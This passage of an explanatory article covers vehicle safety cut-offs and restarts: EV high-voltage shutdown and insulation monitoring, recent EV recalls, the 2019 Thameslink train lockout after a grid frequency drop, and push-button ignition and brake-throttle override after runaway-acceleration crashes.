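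A car usually has no sensor that can detect a fuel leak. Its self-check can test whether modules respond and wires are intact, but a split rubber hose contains no wire. A fuel pressure sensor can't reliably identify a leak either, because the engine controller normally stops the fuel pump after a crash, and pressure can then fall in an intact line as well as in a broken one. To tell them apart, the car would have to run the pump, which could spray petrol from the break. A restart would also run the pump, while the starter motor and its relay made sparks nearby.

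A driver can also fail to smell a fuel leak, because airbag smoke can mask the smell, wind can carry it away, and diesel evaporates much less readily than petrol. That may be why the full procedure includes looking for a leak as well.

Earlier designs relied on the driver even more. Many older Fords had an inertia switch that cut power to the fuel pump when an impact knocked a steel ball off a magnet. The driver restored power by pressing a button, ideally after looking under the car, and the switch could not block the reset.

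An electric car can measure damage to its electrical insulation, which the driver can't smell. The driver may notice smoke, hissing or a strange odour from a damaged battery, but the damage check in the restart steps for the EX40 and the Polestar 2 is only a general one.

### How the high-voltage circuit shuts down

The control unit that fires the airbags and tightens the seat belts also starts the shutdown. It compares its crash sensor readings with stored thresholds and, if the crash is severe enough, signals the battery to disconnect. Polestar (2025) tells rescue crews that the Polestar 4's high-voltage system shuts off automatically when a belt pretensioner or an airbag fires.

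On that signal, the battery controller cuts the current to the coils that hold the contactors closed, and springs pull the contacts apart. If a very large current is flowing, an arc forms between the contacts and may weld them together before they separate. Some carmakers therefore add a pyrotechnic fuse, in which a small explosive charge drives a blade or piston through a copper bar and breaks the circuit within a few milliseconds, whether or not the contactors have opened.

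The cables outside the battery are still live at this point because the capacitors in the motor electronics hold their charge. A resistor, or in some cars the motor windings, drains that charge. Volvo (2025) tells rescuers to allow 10 seconds for the circuit to discharge after a manual shutdown of the EX30.

The voltage falls as *V*(*t*) = *V*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−*t*/*RC*</sup>, where *R* is the resistance and *C* the capacitance. Engineers commonly treat direct current above 60 volts as hazardous. Falling from 400 volts to 60 takes about 1.9 times *RC*, so a car that takes 10 seconds has an *RC* of about 5.3 seconds. With capacitors of 500 microfarads, an assumed but plausible size, the resistor would be about 10,500 ohms. A lower resistance would discharge the capacitors faster, but the resistor would have to withstand more power because it would turn the same energy into heat in less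 time.

The last step is to measure the insulation between the high-voltage circuit and the car's metal body. In a sound car, neither pole of the battery has a good electrical path to the body. One common method starts with the voltage between each pole and the body. Call the larger one *V*<sub>1</sub> and the smaller one *V*<sub>2</sub>. The monitor then connects a known resistor *R*<sub>0</sub> between the body and the pole with the larger voltage, and measures that voltage again as *V*<sub>1</sub>′. The weaker of the two insulation resistances is

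*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> × (1 + *V*<sub>2</sub>/*V*<sub>1</sub>) × (*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>1</sub>′)/*V*<sub>1</sub>′.

Suppose the two voltage readings on a 400-volt car are 360 volts and 40 volts, and connecting a 40,000-ohm resistor lowers the 360-volt reading to about 189. The formula then gives 40,000 ohms.

The method needs a voltage, so while the contactors are open, a monitor on the battery side can test the battery but not the cables beyond it. A self-check before a restart can cover those cables only if the car applies a small test voltage of its own or briefly closes a contactor.

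### What the insulation limits mean

An electric car's battery supplies direct current, which the motor electronics convert to alternating current. UN Regulation 100, which covers electric powertrains, and its US counterpart, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 305, both set minimum isolation resistances of 100 ohms per volt for direct-current circuits and 500 ohms per volt for alternating-current circuits. Both have special rules for when the two kinds of circuit are connected.

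For any circuit, the minimum resistance is the limit *k* times the voltage *V*. By Ohm's law, the largest current that can leak through insulation exactly at the limit is

*I* = *V* / (*k* × *V*) = 1/*k*.

The voltage cancels out, so the rule in effect limits current.

| Circuit | Limit | Minimum at 400 V | Minimum at 800 V | Largest leakage current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct current | 100 ohms per volt | 40 kilohms | 80 kilohms | 10 milliamperes |
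| Alternating current | 500 ohms per volt | 200 kilohms | 400 kilohms | 2 milliamperes |

The limit for alternating current is stricter because alternating current makes muscles seize and disturbs the heart at lower levels than direct current does. If the negative pole leaks current to the car's body, a person who touches both the car's body and the positive pole completes a circuit through the leak. Insulation with a resistance of 40 kilohms limits the current to about 10 milliamperes, which is unpleasant but not normally lethal.

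The insulation does not protect someone who touches both poles at once. With a body resistance of about 1,000 ohms, 400 volts would drive around 0.4 amperes through that person, which is enough to kill. For a rescuer cutting through a crushed car, disconnecting and discharging the cables therefore matters more than the insulation reading.

### Which cut-offs a driver can undo

| Cut-off | What restores it | New part needed |
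|---|---|---|
| Controller stops the fuel pump | A reset, followed by a start | No |
| Contactors open | The controller powers their coils again | Only if the contacts have burned or welded |
| Pyrotechnic fuse fires | A workshop fits another fuse | Yes |
| Rescuers cut a disconnection cable | A workshop repairs the cable | Yes |

The car operates its contactors every time it powers up, so opening them after a crash doesn't necessarily damage them. The EX90 relies on this to reconnect its battery when it leaves safety mode. A pyrotechnic fuse destroys its own conductor, but engineers accept this because the fuse still works after a contactor has welded shut, when it is most needed.

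An irreversible cut-off is the better choice only when the crash signal is nearly certain to be right. If the airbags have fired, the car needs a workshop anyway, so replacing a blown fuse adds little delay. After a light bump, an irreversible cut-off could mean a tow when a resettable one would take a minute to reset. Volvo says that how the EX90 exits its post-crash shutdown depends on the severity of the collision. That would suit a car with both kinds of cut-off, but Volvo does not specify the hardware.

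### A false alarm in a fast lane

If an electric car travelling at 120 km/h in the outside lane wrongly detects a crash, its contactors open and cut power to the motors. The 12-volt battery can still power the steering and brakes for a while, and on a level road the car can coast for more than a kilometre, which is often far enough to reach the hard shoulder. However, Volvo designs the EX90 to try to stop in a controlled manner after a collision. If the false signal also triggers this response, the car may stop in the lane.

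If a false crash signal shuts down an undamaged car, the driver's options depend on the model. An EX90 driver can ask to leave safety mode, and the car should pass its check, but an EX30 driver has no procedure to follow. Even the EX90 may fail its check if the false signal came from a broken crash sensor, because the sensor is still broken when the check runs. This is a real fault in a safety system, though it hardly affects the car's ability to drive 50 metres.

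In 2025 BMW recalled electric i4, i5, i7 and iX cars because a related kind of false alarm could make their software shut down the high-voltage system. NHTSA (2025) first put the number of recalled cars at 70,852. BMW raised it to 71,286 in its filing of 23 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V395* (2025), and estimated that 0.1% of them had the defect.

The cars monitor their electrical insulation while driving. A single leak from the high-voltage circuit to the body is a fault, but it does not give current a complete path. Two leaks from opposite poles can complete the path, creating a risk of shock or overheating. BMW's software could not reliably distinguish one leak from two, so in some cars it treated a single leak as two and switched off the high voltage as a precaution.

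BMW believes about 43 warranty claims involved a loss of drive for this reason above roughly 20 mph (32 km/h), or about one for every 1,660 cars recalled. It knew of no accidents or injuries. The filing does not record how many drivers could restart their cars, so these figures cannot show how often drivers were stranded.

The shutdown came 15 to 20 seconds after a red warning, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to cover about 420 to 560 metres. BMW pointed out in *Safety Recall 25V-395 Electric Drive Motor Software* (2025) that power steering and power braking stayed on, and told owners they could keep driving until the remedy was available. The delay makes sense for a fault that may be dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone. After a crash, however, a rescuer might reach a live cable before the delay ended.

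BMW took years to find the cause. The first warranty claims dated from 2021 and 2022, and BMW's early analyses pointed to debris that had entered some motors during production. After talks with South Korea's transport ministry, BMW decided on 6 June 2025 to issue a recall. The fix was a software update, which BMW could send over the air. Adding a second insulation sensor would not have helped if the software still misread the result.

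Other recent recalls have the same effect on the road but leave the driver with different chances of a restart:

- **Mercedes-Benz.** Too many diagnostic requests could overload the battery software of almost 15,000 US cars and open the contactors. Restarting the car cleared the problem, though it could come back without notice, as InsideEVs' *Mercedes-Benz Recalls 15,000 EVs Because Batteries Might Shut Down While Driving* reported.
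- **Tesla.** Tesla's *Model 3/Y Battery Pack Contactor Recall* concerns a poor coil connection that can let a contactor open suddenly. NHTSA (2025) counted 12,963 cars. In a parked car, the fault can keep the driver from shifting into drive, according to WardsAuto. That resembles a refusal, but the cause is a broken part that Tesla has to replace.
- **Toyota, Lexus and Subaru.** A fault in the battery's control unit can shut down the electric drive at any speed, Toyota found in tests described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V393* (2026). Steering and braking kept working, but stability control could fail. *Loss of drive power* (2026), a recall tracker's entry, gives the total as 20,991 vehicles.

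### Battery damage that a self-check can miss

A post-crash check can also make the opposite error and pass a dangerous car. A battery controller measures voltage, temperature and insulation, so it cannot detect a dented cell whose internal layers are nearly touching. Volvo says in the EX30 manual that the car "can't detect all types of damage or predict their consequences".

If coolant leaks from the battery's cooling system, the battery can become unstable and go into thermal runaway, a reaction in which a hot cell heats neighbouring cells until they burn too. Volvo (2024) tells crews in its rescue sheet for the EX30 to check the coolant reservoir and to treat a rising battery temperature as a possible warning sign. The car may have nothing abnormal to measure in the first minute after a crash, so it could pass its self-check, drive to the hard shoulder and catch fire hours later.

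Refusing the restart would do little to prevent a battery fire. Open contactors isolate the battery from the rest of the car but leave the energy in its cells, so a short circuit inside a cell can start a fire while the car stands still. The lockout is much better at protecting people from damaged cables and motor electronics, which carry no high voltage once the battery has disconnected and the capacitors have drained.

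If the battery has hidden damage, the danger therefore depends more on how long people stay in the car than on whether it moves. Moving 50 metres at 20 km/h takes nine seconds, plus up to a minute for the check, so the expected harm of a restart stays low. A drive home would increase that harm with every minute. Volvo's limit on distance and its warning against staying in the car both fit this reasoning.

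A successful restart creates a smaller problem for rescuers. In the EX90, the safety mode message means that the propulsion system is off (Volvo, 2025). Polestar (2024) says the same of the message in the Polestar 3 and gives rescuers a separate shutdown procedure for when it is not lit. A driver who resets the car and parks it on the hard shoulder may have cleared the message and reconnected the battery. The car will be silent whether its propulsion system is on or off, so rescuers have to shut it down by hand before anyone starts cutting.

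## Trains that drivers could not restart, 9 August 2019

The lockout that stranded commuter trains around London in August 2019 is better documented than those in cars, which carmakers seldom explain in public, because Britain's rail regulator investigated it. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains why the manufacturer, Siemens, had stopped drivers from clearing certain faults themselves and why one of those faults should not have been included.

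A stranded train blocks the trains behind it, which cannot steer around it. Otherwise, its driver is in much the same situation as the driver of a locked-out car.

### From a lightning strike to a shutdown

The British grid supplies alternating current at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The grid operator keeps backup power ready to stop such a fall.

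On Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Equipment on the line cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, which is routine. But an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators cut out at almost the same moment. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) puts this first loss at 1,481 megawatts. The company, which balanced the grid at the time, had backup for 1,000 megawatts.

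| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Lightning strikes the line and generators begin to drop out |
| 16:52:58 | Backup power stops the fall at 49.1 Hz |
| 16:53:18 | The frequency recovers to 49.2 Hz |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine fails and the frequency falls again |
| About 16:53:40 | The frequency drops below 49.0 Hz and the trains shut down |
| 16:53:49 | At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays start to cut off about 1.1 million customers |
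| 16:57:15 | The frequency returns to 50 Hz |
| 17:37 | All customers have power again |

The time when the frequency fell to 49.0 Hz comes from the grid operator's simulation. The regulator reported that the frequency then stayed below 49.0 Hz for about 33 seconds, but Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), which ran the trains, gave 16 seconds in a technical review appended to National Grid ESO (2019).

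The trains were Siemens Class 700 and Class 717 electric units, and their overhead lines stayed live throughout. When the supply frequency fell below 49.0 Hz, the trains' software responded within 200 milliseconds by shutting down the converter that turns alternating current from the overhead line into direct current for the motor electronics. GTR's other trains on the same supply, some decades older, kept running.

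A train with its converter off ran on its battery, which could not drive the motors. Passengers lost the air conditioning, the power sockets and the information screens, and the lighting dimmed. The fans still brought in outside air, and the driver could still make announcements and radio the control centre.

### Two software versions

Drivers tried to restore power but failed. GTR's control centre then diagnosed the problem and told all the affected drivers by radio to do a *battery reset*, a reboot of the train that takes about ten minutes. Some trains recovered after the reset, but others stayed locked out.

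Siemens was partway through replacing the trains' control software. Trains with version 3.25.x had entered a temporary lockout, which the battery reset cleared, but those with version 3.27.x had entered a permanent one. A technician had to travel to each of these trains and release it with a laptop, much as a workshop has to release a Volvo truck after a failed update.

The regulator and GTR describe the change between the versions differently. According to the regulator, Siemens introduced the permanent lockout in version 3.27.x and made low supply frequency one of its triggers. According to GTR's review, the permanent lockout already existed, and drivers could clear it with a battery reset until version 3.27 removed that option. If GTR is right, low frequency may already have been wrongly listed as a trigger under the old software. Nobody would have had much reason to notice, because a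 driver could clear the lockout in ten minutes.

### Why Siemens took the reset away from drivers

Siemens had found a real danger in the older software. It could arise in four steps:

1. The control software detects a serious fault, such as a damaged electrical component, and cuts the power to it.
2. The driver sees that the train has lost power but may not know which fault caused it.
3. The driver carries out a battery reset to get the train moving and keep the service running.
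4. The reset clears the lockout, and power returns to the damaged component.

The overhead line carries 25,000 volts, so the last step could start a fire or electrocute someone. According to the Office of Rail and Road, this could easily happen, because a battery reset cleared many kinds of lockout, only some of which involved a safety-related fault.

Experience would make a driver more likely to use the reset. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 lockout in 200 involves a dangerous fault. A driver who resets 20 lockouts without knowing their causes has roughly a 10% chance of restoring power to a train with a dangerous fault at least once, and a 90% chance of finding every reset harmless and therefore trusting it more.

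Sending a technician makes sense when the fault may have damaged the train, because the technician can examine the cause before clearing the lockout. Rail journalist Roger Ford, in his column Informed Sources (2019), gives the change a narrower purpose, to protect a component in the traction equipment. The two explanations are compatible, since a component that fails under power can also endanger people.

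Siemens had the software distinguish dangerous faults from harmless ones, so its engineers had to put every condition in the right category beforehand. Siemens could instead have let drivers do the reset and shown the cause of each lockout on the cab display. A driver who read "supply frequency low" would have known that the fault was outside the train. But drivers would have had to judge which faults were dangerous, often under pressure from a control centre and several hundred passengers.

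### Why low frequency did not belong on the list

The Office of Rail and Road understood the frequency limit as a way to keep the converter from interfering with signalling. Many British lines use *track circuits* to detect trains, passing a small electric current through the rails. When a train's wheels connect the two rails, the signalling system registers that section of track as occupied.

The current that drives the train also returns through the rails. It includes harmonics, which are weaker currents at multiples of its main frequency. Informed Sources explains that designers keep these harmonics away from frequencies that could affect track circuits, but the harmonics' frequencies change with the supply frequency. In the worst case, a track circuit could show a section as clear with a train still in it.

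The *n*th harmonic of a supply frequency *f* has a frequency of *n* × *f*. When the grid frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 Hz, the *n*th harmonic therefore fell by *n* × 1.2 Hz.

| Harmonic | At 50 Hz | At 48.8 Hz | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 150 Hz | 146.4 Hz | 3.6 Hz |
| 11th | 550 Hz | 536.8 Hz | 13.2 Hz |
| 35th | 1,750 Hz | 1,708 Hz | 42 Hz |

A small drop in supply frequency can therefore move a high harmonic a long way, possibly into a range that a track circuit uses. This justifies switching the converter off, but only until the supply frequency is back in range. The harmonics are then back in range too, and the train has no damage for a technician to find. The regulator concluded that the lockout could have cleared by itself at that point, apparently with no added safety risk.

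Unlike a car, which needs a stored record of a crash, a train does not need a record that the supply frequency was low a minute ago, because it can measure the frequency at any moment.

The purpose of the limit is not entirely clear. GTR's review mentions both safety and the protection of low-power electronics. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB Power System Disruption* (2019), an interim report by a body of government, regulator and industry members, mentions only the trains' own systems and electronics. If the electronics were at risk, Siemens would have had some reason to test them before restoring power. But the trains with older software returned to service after a reboot, and Siemens accepted that a temporary drop in frequency should not have required a permanent lockout.

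According to Informed Sources, Siemens also ruled out signalling protection as the reason drivers could not restart the trains. This fits the regulator's account that interference caused the shutdown and the choice of lockout prolonged it.

### Stopping at 49 Hz and restarting at 49.5

In an email to the regulator, Siemens described an original design for the Class 700 that needed no action from the driver. The converters would stop when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz and restart when it rose above 49.5 Hz. Between the two values, they would stay as they were, on or off.

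Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*. Household thermostats use it too, to stop the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds when the room is close to the chosen temperature.

A train that uses the same frequency threshold for stopping and restarting can stop repeatedly when the grid frequency fluctuates. On 9 August, the frequency fell to 49.1 Hz, rose to 49.2 Hz, then fell to 48.8 Hz. A train with a single threshold at 49.15 Hz would have stopped, restarted and stopped again in little more than a minute. If it had waited for 49.5 Hz before restarting, it would have stopped only once.

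A wider gap between the two thresholds makes repeated stops less likely but keeps the train waiting longer. The upper threshold of 49.5 Hz is a natural choice because it is also the bottom of the grid's normal range. At that level the supply has largely recovered, and the grid can better handle dozens of trains drawing power again.

Under the design Siemens described, the trains would have lost power at about 16:53:40 and regained it before 16:57:15, when the grid was back at 50 Hz. The interruption would have lasted less than four minutes, and most passengers would probably have assumed the train had stopped at a red signal. The driver would still have had to get the train moving.

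No affected train is known to have recovered through the automatic restart. Even those with the older software needed a battery reset, and the regulator does not explain why the automatic restart failed. Siemens instead told GTR that drivers were meant to be able to recover every train with a battery reset. The only point common to both accounts is that no train should have needed a technician.

The Office of Rail and Road found that the trains behaved as their software was designed to, although their collective response was "not an explicit intention". GTR called the permanent lockout unintended. In road-vehicle terms, this was closer to a flaw in the specification than to a malfunction, since the sensors measured the frequency correctly and the software applied its rule.

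### One cause, every train

Most conditions that trigger a permanent lockout arise inside a single train. A damaged component on one train doesn't affect other trains, so an operator can manage with a few technicians. But the supply frequency is the same for every train on the grid, and trains with the same software respond to it in the same way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 60 trains has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of developing a fault that needs a technician, independently of the others. The operator would then need a technician about once every 17 days. Two or more trains would need one on the same day only about once in 600 days, and 30 trains would almost never do so. An operator with plenty of technicians for independent faults can therefore have far too few when the same fault affects many trains at once. A power cut has similarly stopped many robotaxis at once.

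The disruption would have been worse if Siemens had finished installing software version 3.27.x on every train, because all of those that shut down would then have needed a technician. The shutdown also affected only trains running on alternating current. Class 700 trains can also run on direct current from a third rail, which supplies much of the network south of London.

The regulator counted 18 technicians with laptops in the first group sent out, and GTR counted 17. GTR said another 24 joined them within the next hour. The trains were far apart, and some were hard to reach. Even if each technician in the first group had reached a different train immediately, at least 12 of the 30 locked-out trains would have had to wait.

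Some passengers spent up to eight hours on board, according to Informed Sources. Staff evacuated others to stations or led them along the track. The regulator reported no injuries, but walking beside a railway exposes people to uneven ground, electrified rails and possibly moving trains. The permanent lockout was meant to prevent fire and electrocution, but it led to passengers walking along the track after an event that had damaged nothing on the trains.

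The disruption spread to trains that had no fault, including two Class 387 trains that got stuck behind locked-out ones. Across all affected routes, operators cancelled 371 services and part-cancelled 220, and delays totalled 14,428 minutes. National Grid ESO reported that London St Pancras and King's Cross closed for several hours because of overcrowding. Some trains ended the night in the wrong place, which disrupted services early on Saturday.

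These totals are slightly too high as a measure of the lockouts' effect, because they include 428 minutes of delay on Merseyside, where the Wirral line lost traction power when the grid's relays cut off customers. But more than three-quarters of the cancellations were in the two London North Eastern areas, which include the lines into King's Cross and St Pancras.

The regulator says full service returned within 24 hours, but the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee says in its final report, *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), that major delays lasted into Sunday 11 August. By either account, the railway took far longer to recover than the grid, which reconnected all its customers within 45 minutes.

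### How many trains shut down

The official counts conflict, even within the regulator's report.

| Source | Trains shut down | Restarted by drivers | Needed a technician | Trains evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Rail and Road, main text | 29 | 7 | 22 | 30 |
| Office of Rail and Road, conclusion | Not given | Not given | 30 | 23 |
| GTR's review | About 60 | 27 or 28 | About 30 | 23 |
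| Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, interim report | 60 | About half | About half | Not given |
| Informed Sources | About 60 | Not given | 31 | Not given |

The energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) also gives 29 trains shut down and 22 permanently locked out. This only weakly supports the lower count, because Ofgem had worked with the rail regulator and the two published their reports on the same day. The higher figures may also share a source, since GTR gave its review to the grid operator within a month of the outage.

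GTR's count is more likely to be right than the lower one. GTR ran the trains and knew where it had sent technicians, and the rail regulator reached the same figures of 30 technician resets and 23 evacuations. The choice of count matters for judging the software, because drivers restarted almost half the trains by GTR's count but fewer than a quarter by the lower one. By either count, more trains were locked out than there were technicians ready to leave at once.

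### Which frequency limit applied

The trains shut down at 49.0 Hz, although two rail standards allow the supply to fall to 47.0 Hz. The frequency stayed well above 47.0 Hz on 9 August. But a note to one of the standards, the European standard EN 50163, says that vehicles will operate only between 49 and 51 Hz. Outside that range, "the vehicles performance may be reduced or the vehicle drives shall be disconnected".

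Siemens told GTR that it had designed the trains to comply with this note. But GTR's review cites Siemens' own technical specification, which said the trains would keep running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz. Network Rail, which owns the tracks and overhead lines, warned in its guidance that the supply could fall that far in extreme conditions, and the contract for the trains required Siemens to comply with this guidance.

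| Limit | Basis | Would trains with this limit have shut down on 9 August? |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | Note to EN 50163 | Yes |
| 48.5 Hz, for short periods | Siemens' specification and Network Rail's guidance | No |
| 47.0 Hz | EN 50163 and the British standard GL/RT1210 | No |

The lowest frequency that day was about 48.8 Hz, so trains built to the 48.5 Hz specification would have kept running, whatever kind of lockout they had. The rail regulator found no breach of the railway interoperability regulations that would justify enforcement. It did not discuss the 48.5 Hz specification.

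The note permits a shutdown below 49 Hz, but the passage does not specify how the train should recover, and recovery was the part of the design that stranded people. Siemens could comply with the note whether the train restarted automatically, was reset by the driver or needed a technician.

The grid's relays begin to disconnect customers at 48.8 Hz, as a last resort to keep the whole system from collapsing. The 49.0 Hz limit also meant that GTR's trains shut down before this point, while homes and offices beside the line still had power.

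Bialek's *A Curious Incident of Trains in the Rush Time* describes a similar event in May 2008, when two power stations failed independently and the grid frequency fell below 48.8 Hz. About 580,000 customers lost power, but the event affected no critical infrastructure. The Class 700 and 717 trains did not enter service until years later.

The rail regulator thought Siemens had apparently given little weight to the disruption a lockout could cause, since such large drops in frequency are unusual. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee knew of only one earlier loss of generation on this scale in 25 years, in 2008. Two events in about 25 years is a rate of 0.08 a year. If that rate held, a fleet that runs for 30 years would have about a 90% chance of meeting at least one, so its designers should expect such an event even though it is very unlikely on any given day.

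### The software fix

The Office of Rail and Road listed three actions on the trains' software. Siemens was to install a patch on every Class 700 and 717 train so that a drop in frequency would no longer cause a permanent lockout. Siemens was also to check that every other condition on its list justified a permanent lockout. All train operators were to be told of the risk, check their fleets and correct them where necessary.

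Work on the patch had begun soon after the event. GTR said it would restore the automatic restart above 49.5 Hz, without a reboot or a laptop. Informed Sources reported that Siemens engineers were verifying the patch in early September 2019 and planned to try it first on a Class 717. Siemens also promised to investigate how the trains could keep running briefly at 48.5 Hz.

GTR and Siemens decided not to go back to the older software while they waited for the patch, although it would have let drivers restart the trains. They feared that reverting could leave too few trains available for service, and after talking to National Grid they judged it extremely unlikely that the grid frequency would fall below 49 Hz again before the patch was ready. The older software would also have let a battery reset clear serious faults, which was the danger Siemens had set out to remove.

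The main fix appears to have reached the trains. In an update to The Register's *Train-knackering software design blunder discovered after lightning sparked Thameslink megadelay* (2020), GTR's chief operating officer, Steve White, said that Siemens had modified all the trains and that none now needed a technician to restart. This claim comes from the operator rather than an independent check.

White was describing "this rare but disruptive event", so he presumably meant restarts after a drop in frequency. If the change covered every lockout, drivers could again unknowingly restore power to a burnt or broken component. He did not mention the lower limit of 48.5 Hz or the review of the other triggers. That review matters because any other condition that affects many trains at once, such as a disturbance in the supply voltage, could strand a fleet in the same way if it also required a technician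 to restart each train.

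## Push-button ignition and alcohol interlocks: moving and stationary vehicles

Many push-button ignitions turn off the engine at a single tap when the car is parked but ignore the same tap at speed. Alcohol interlocks, which test the driver's breath, can keep a parked car's engine from starting but must not shut off a running one. Both work this way because stopping the engine is nearly harmless in a parked car but can cause a crash in a moving one.

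### Why a short press does nothing at speed

A driver is more likely to press a dashboard button by accident than to turn a mechanical key, for instance by hitting it with a wrist or a bracelet while reaching for another control. If that stopped the engine of a parked car, the driver would only have to restart it. In a moving car, the driver would lose drive at once and could soon lose the power assistance for the steering and brakes.

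The controller cannot detect the driver's intent, so it relies on how long the button is pressed. It treats a press shorter than a set threshold as accidental and ignores it. A longer threshold filters out more accidental presses but makes it harder to stop the engine in an emergency, such as a fire or a stuck accelerator.

Drivers rarely practise that emergency. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) quotes NASA engineers who helped NHTSA investigate unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The engineers found that drivers in an emergency fall back on "the well-learned, oft-practiced, always-successful procedure" of pushing the button briefly. Brief pushes fail at speed, however many times the driver repeats them.

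In July 2007, a Toyota Camry in California accelerated out of control and hit a Honda Accord, killing the Accord's driver. The Camry's driver told investigators that he had pressed the power button several times. He did not know that in a moving car he had to hold it down for three seconds.

NHTSA described the same problem that year, in an investigation of cars whose floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Its *VRTC Memorandum Report EA07-010* covers tests of a 2007 Lexus ES 350 and a survey of owners, which indicated that few knew about the three-second delay. Many also complained that Neutral was hard to find on the gear selector. Stopping the test car took more than 150 pounds of force on the brake pedal, compared with 30 pounds in normal driving. An engine at full throttle produces little of the vacuum that boosts the brakes, so the driver has to supply most of the force.

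### The Lexus crash of August 2009

On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving a 2009 Lexus ES 350 near San Diego with his wife, daughter and brother-in-law. A dealer had lent him the car that morning while it serviced his own. At about 18:35, a passenger phoned emergency services to report that the accelerator was stuck. The Lexus reached the end of State Route 125, hit a Ford Explorer, broke through a fence, struck an embankment and burned in a dry riverbed. All four people in the Lexus died.

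The San Diego County Sheriff's Department led the investigation, and Hill (2009), a sergeant there, sent its findings to NHTSA. Investigators used the emergency call to time the car between a landmark the passenger mentioned and the first impact, and calculated a speed of at least 112.8 mph (182 km/h).

Investigators concluded that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. The rubber mat belonged in a larger Lexus model, and its retaining clips were not attached. The fire had fused the pedal to the mat. When investigators put the same type of mat in another ES 350, the pedal stuck each time they pressed it by hand. The brakes showed signs of long, heavy use, which had most likely caused them to fail.

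Another customer had borrowed the same Lexus a few days earlier, and the accelerator had stuck at 80 to 85 mph. He braked and pressed the ignition button "a few times", but the engine kept running. Once he had slowed to 25 to 30 mph, he shifted into Neutral and stopped the car, then found the pedal caught under the mat. He told investigators that he had not known about the three-second hold and that he had reported the incident to the dealer's receptionist.

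Investigators could not say whether Saylor had tried to switch off the engine. The crash and fire had damaged the car's data recorder, and Toyota's technicians could retrieve nothing from it. The gear selector was in Drive afterwards, but investigators could not determine which gear the car had been in before the impact. Saylor's own Lexus also had a push-button ignition, and its manual explained the three-second hold, but the investigators thought it unlikely that he knew about the delay.

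The crash therefore does not prove that the car ignored a stop command from Saylor, though the earlier driver's account does show that short presses failed in the same car. Even a correct press would have taken three seconds, during which Saylor's car would have travelled 528 feet (161 metres), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*.

### How long a press should be

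An SAE International committee began work on a common design for keyless ignition in early 2009, before the crash, and published a recommended practice, J2948, in January 2011. NHTSA used parts of it in its own proposal that December.

| Design | What stops the engine of a moving car | Distance covered during the hold at 120 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 Lexus ES 350 | A hold of three seconds | 161 m |
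| SAE J2948 | A hold of 0.5 to 2 seconds, or two or three presses in a row | 27 to 107 m |
| NHTSA's 2011 proposal | A hold of just over 0.5 seconds | 27 m |

SAE's practice made the usual mistake, pressing the button repeatedly, a valid command. A driver who jabs at the button in a panic will soon have pressed it three times, and three presses are unlikely to happen by accident.

NHTSA left out the repeated presses and proposed the same half-second hold for parked and moving cars. The engine would have to stop within one second of the first touch. Drivers would then practise the emergency procedure every time they parked, and NHTSA expected them to have no reason to jab at the button. This argument is weakened because the proposal did not regulate how long a driver must press to start the engine. Some cars started after a 60-millisecond tap, and customers disliked waiting even half a second.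 A tap on the same button could therefore still start the engine but fail to stop it.

NHTSA did not know whether accidental shutdowns were more dangerous than being unable to stop the engine in an emergency, so it asked for data. It also suggested that carmakers could prevent many accidental presses by putting the button somewhere else.

Some manufacturers' cars instead shifted into Neutral when the driver pressed the button while moving, and kept the engine running to preserve power assistance for the steering and brakes. NHTSA was inclined to forbid this as a substitute for switching off the engine, because a driver who hears it still running may think the command has failed. The experience of the earlier borrower of the Lexus gives some support to both sides, since Neutral let him stop but the engine made a loud, racing whine as soon as he selected it.

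The agency also decided against a *limp-home* mode, which would let the car continue at reduced power, because whatever had opened the throttle might affect that mode too. A separate red kill switch, like the one US law requires on motorcycles, would have added cost without clear evidence that drivers would find it easier to use. Some cars did not let the driver stop the engine while the car was moving, and the proposal would have banned that design.

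Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2012) supported the proposal's purpose but thought some of its details did not go far enough. The proposal does not appear to have become a rule and seems unlikely to become one soon. The US transport department's July 2026 agenda prioritizes automated vehicles and leaves most other rules for later, according to the law firm Sidley (2026).

### Giving the brake priority over the accelerator

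A *brake-throttle override* stops unwanted acceleration without using the ignition button. If both pedals are down, the software cuts power to the throttle (Insurance Journal, 2019). The driver doesn't have to learn a special procedure, because most people brake when a car speeds up by itself.

The system would probably have helped in the Lexus, where the pedal was trapped and the brakes showed prolonged use. It would not help a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake, because only one pedal is pressed. Designers also have to allow for drivers who press both pedals on purpose, for example when starting on a steep hill.

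In April 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring brake-throttle override in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) with electronic throttle control. It withdrew the proposal in May 2019 in the notice *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*. By then, carmakers had voluntarily fitted the system to all 2018 passenger vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Withdraws Brake Throttle Override Mandate*. Safety advocates objected that manufacturers may have done so only because they expected a rule, and could later leave the system out or sell it as an option. Without a rule, there is also no federal test of whether a car stops quickly enough when the driver presses both the brake and the accelerator.

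### Restarting an engine while the car is rolling

If the engine stops on the move, the driver of an automatic usually can't restart it by pressing the button in Drive, because of the starter interlock that US law requires. The exact steps depend on the model, but a typical sequence is:

1. Keep steering, and avoid pumping the brakes. The brake booster holds enough vacuum for only a few presses.
2. Move the selector to Neutral. Park is for a stationary car, and selecting it at speed may damage the gearbox.
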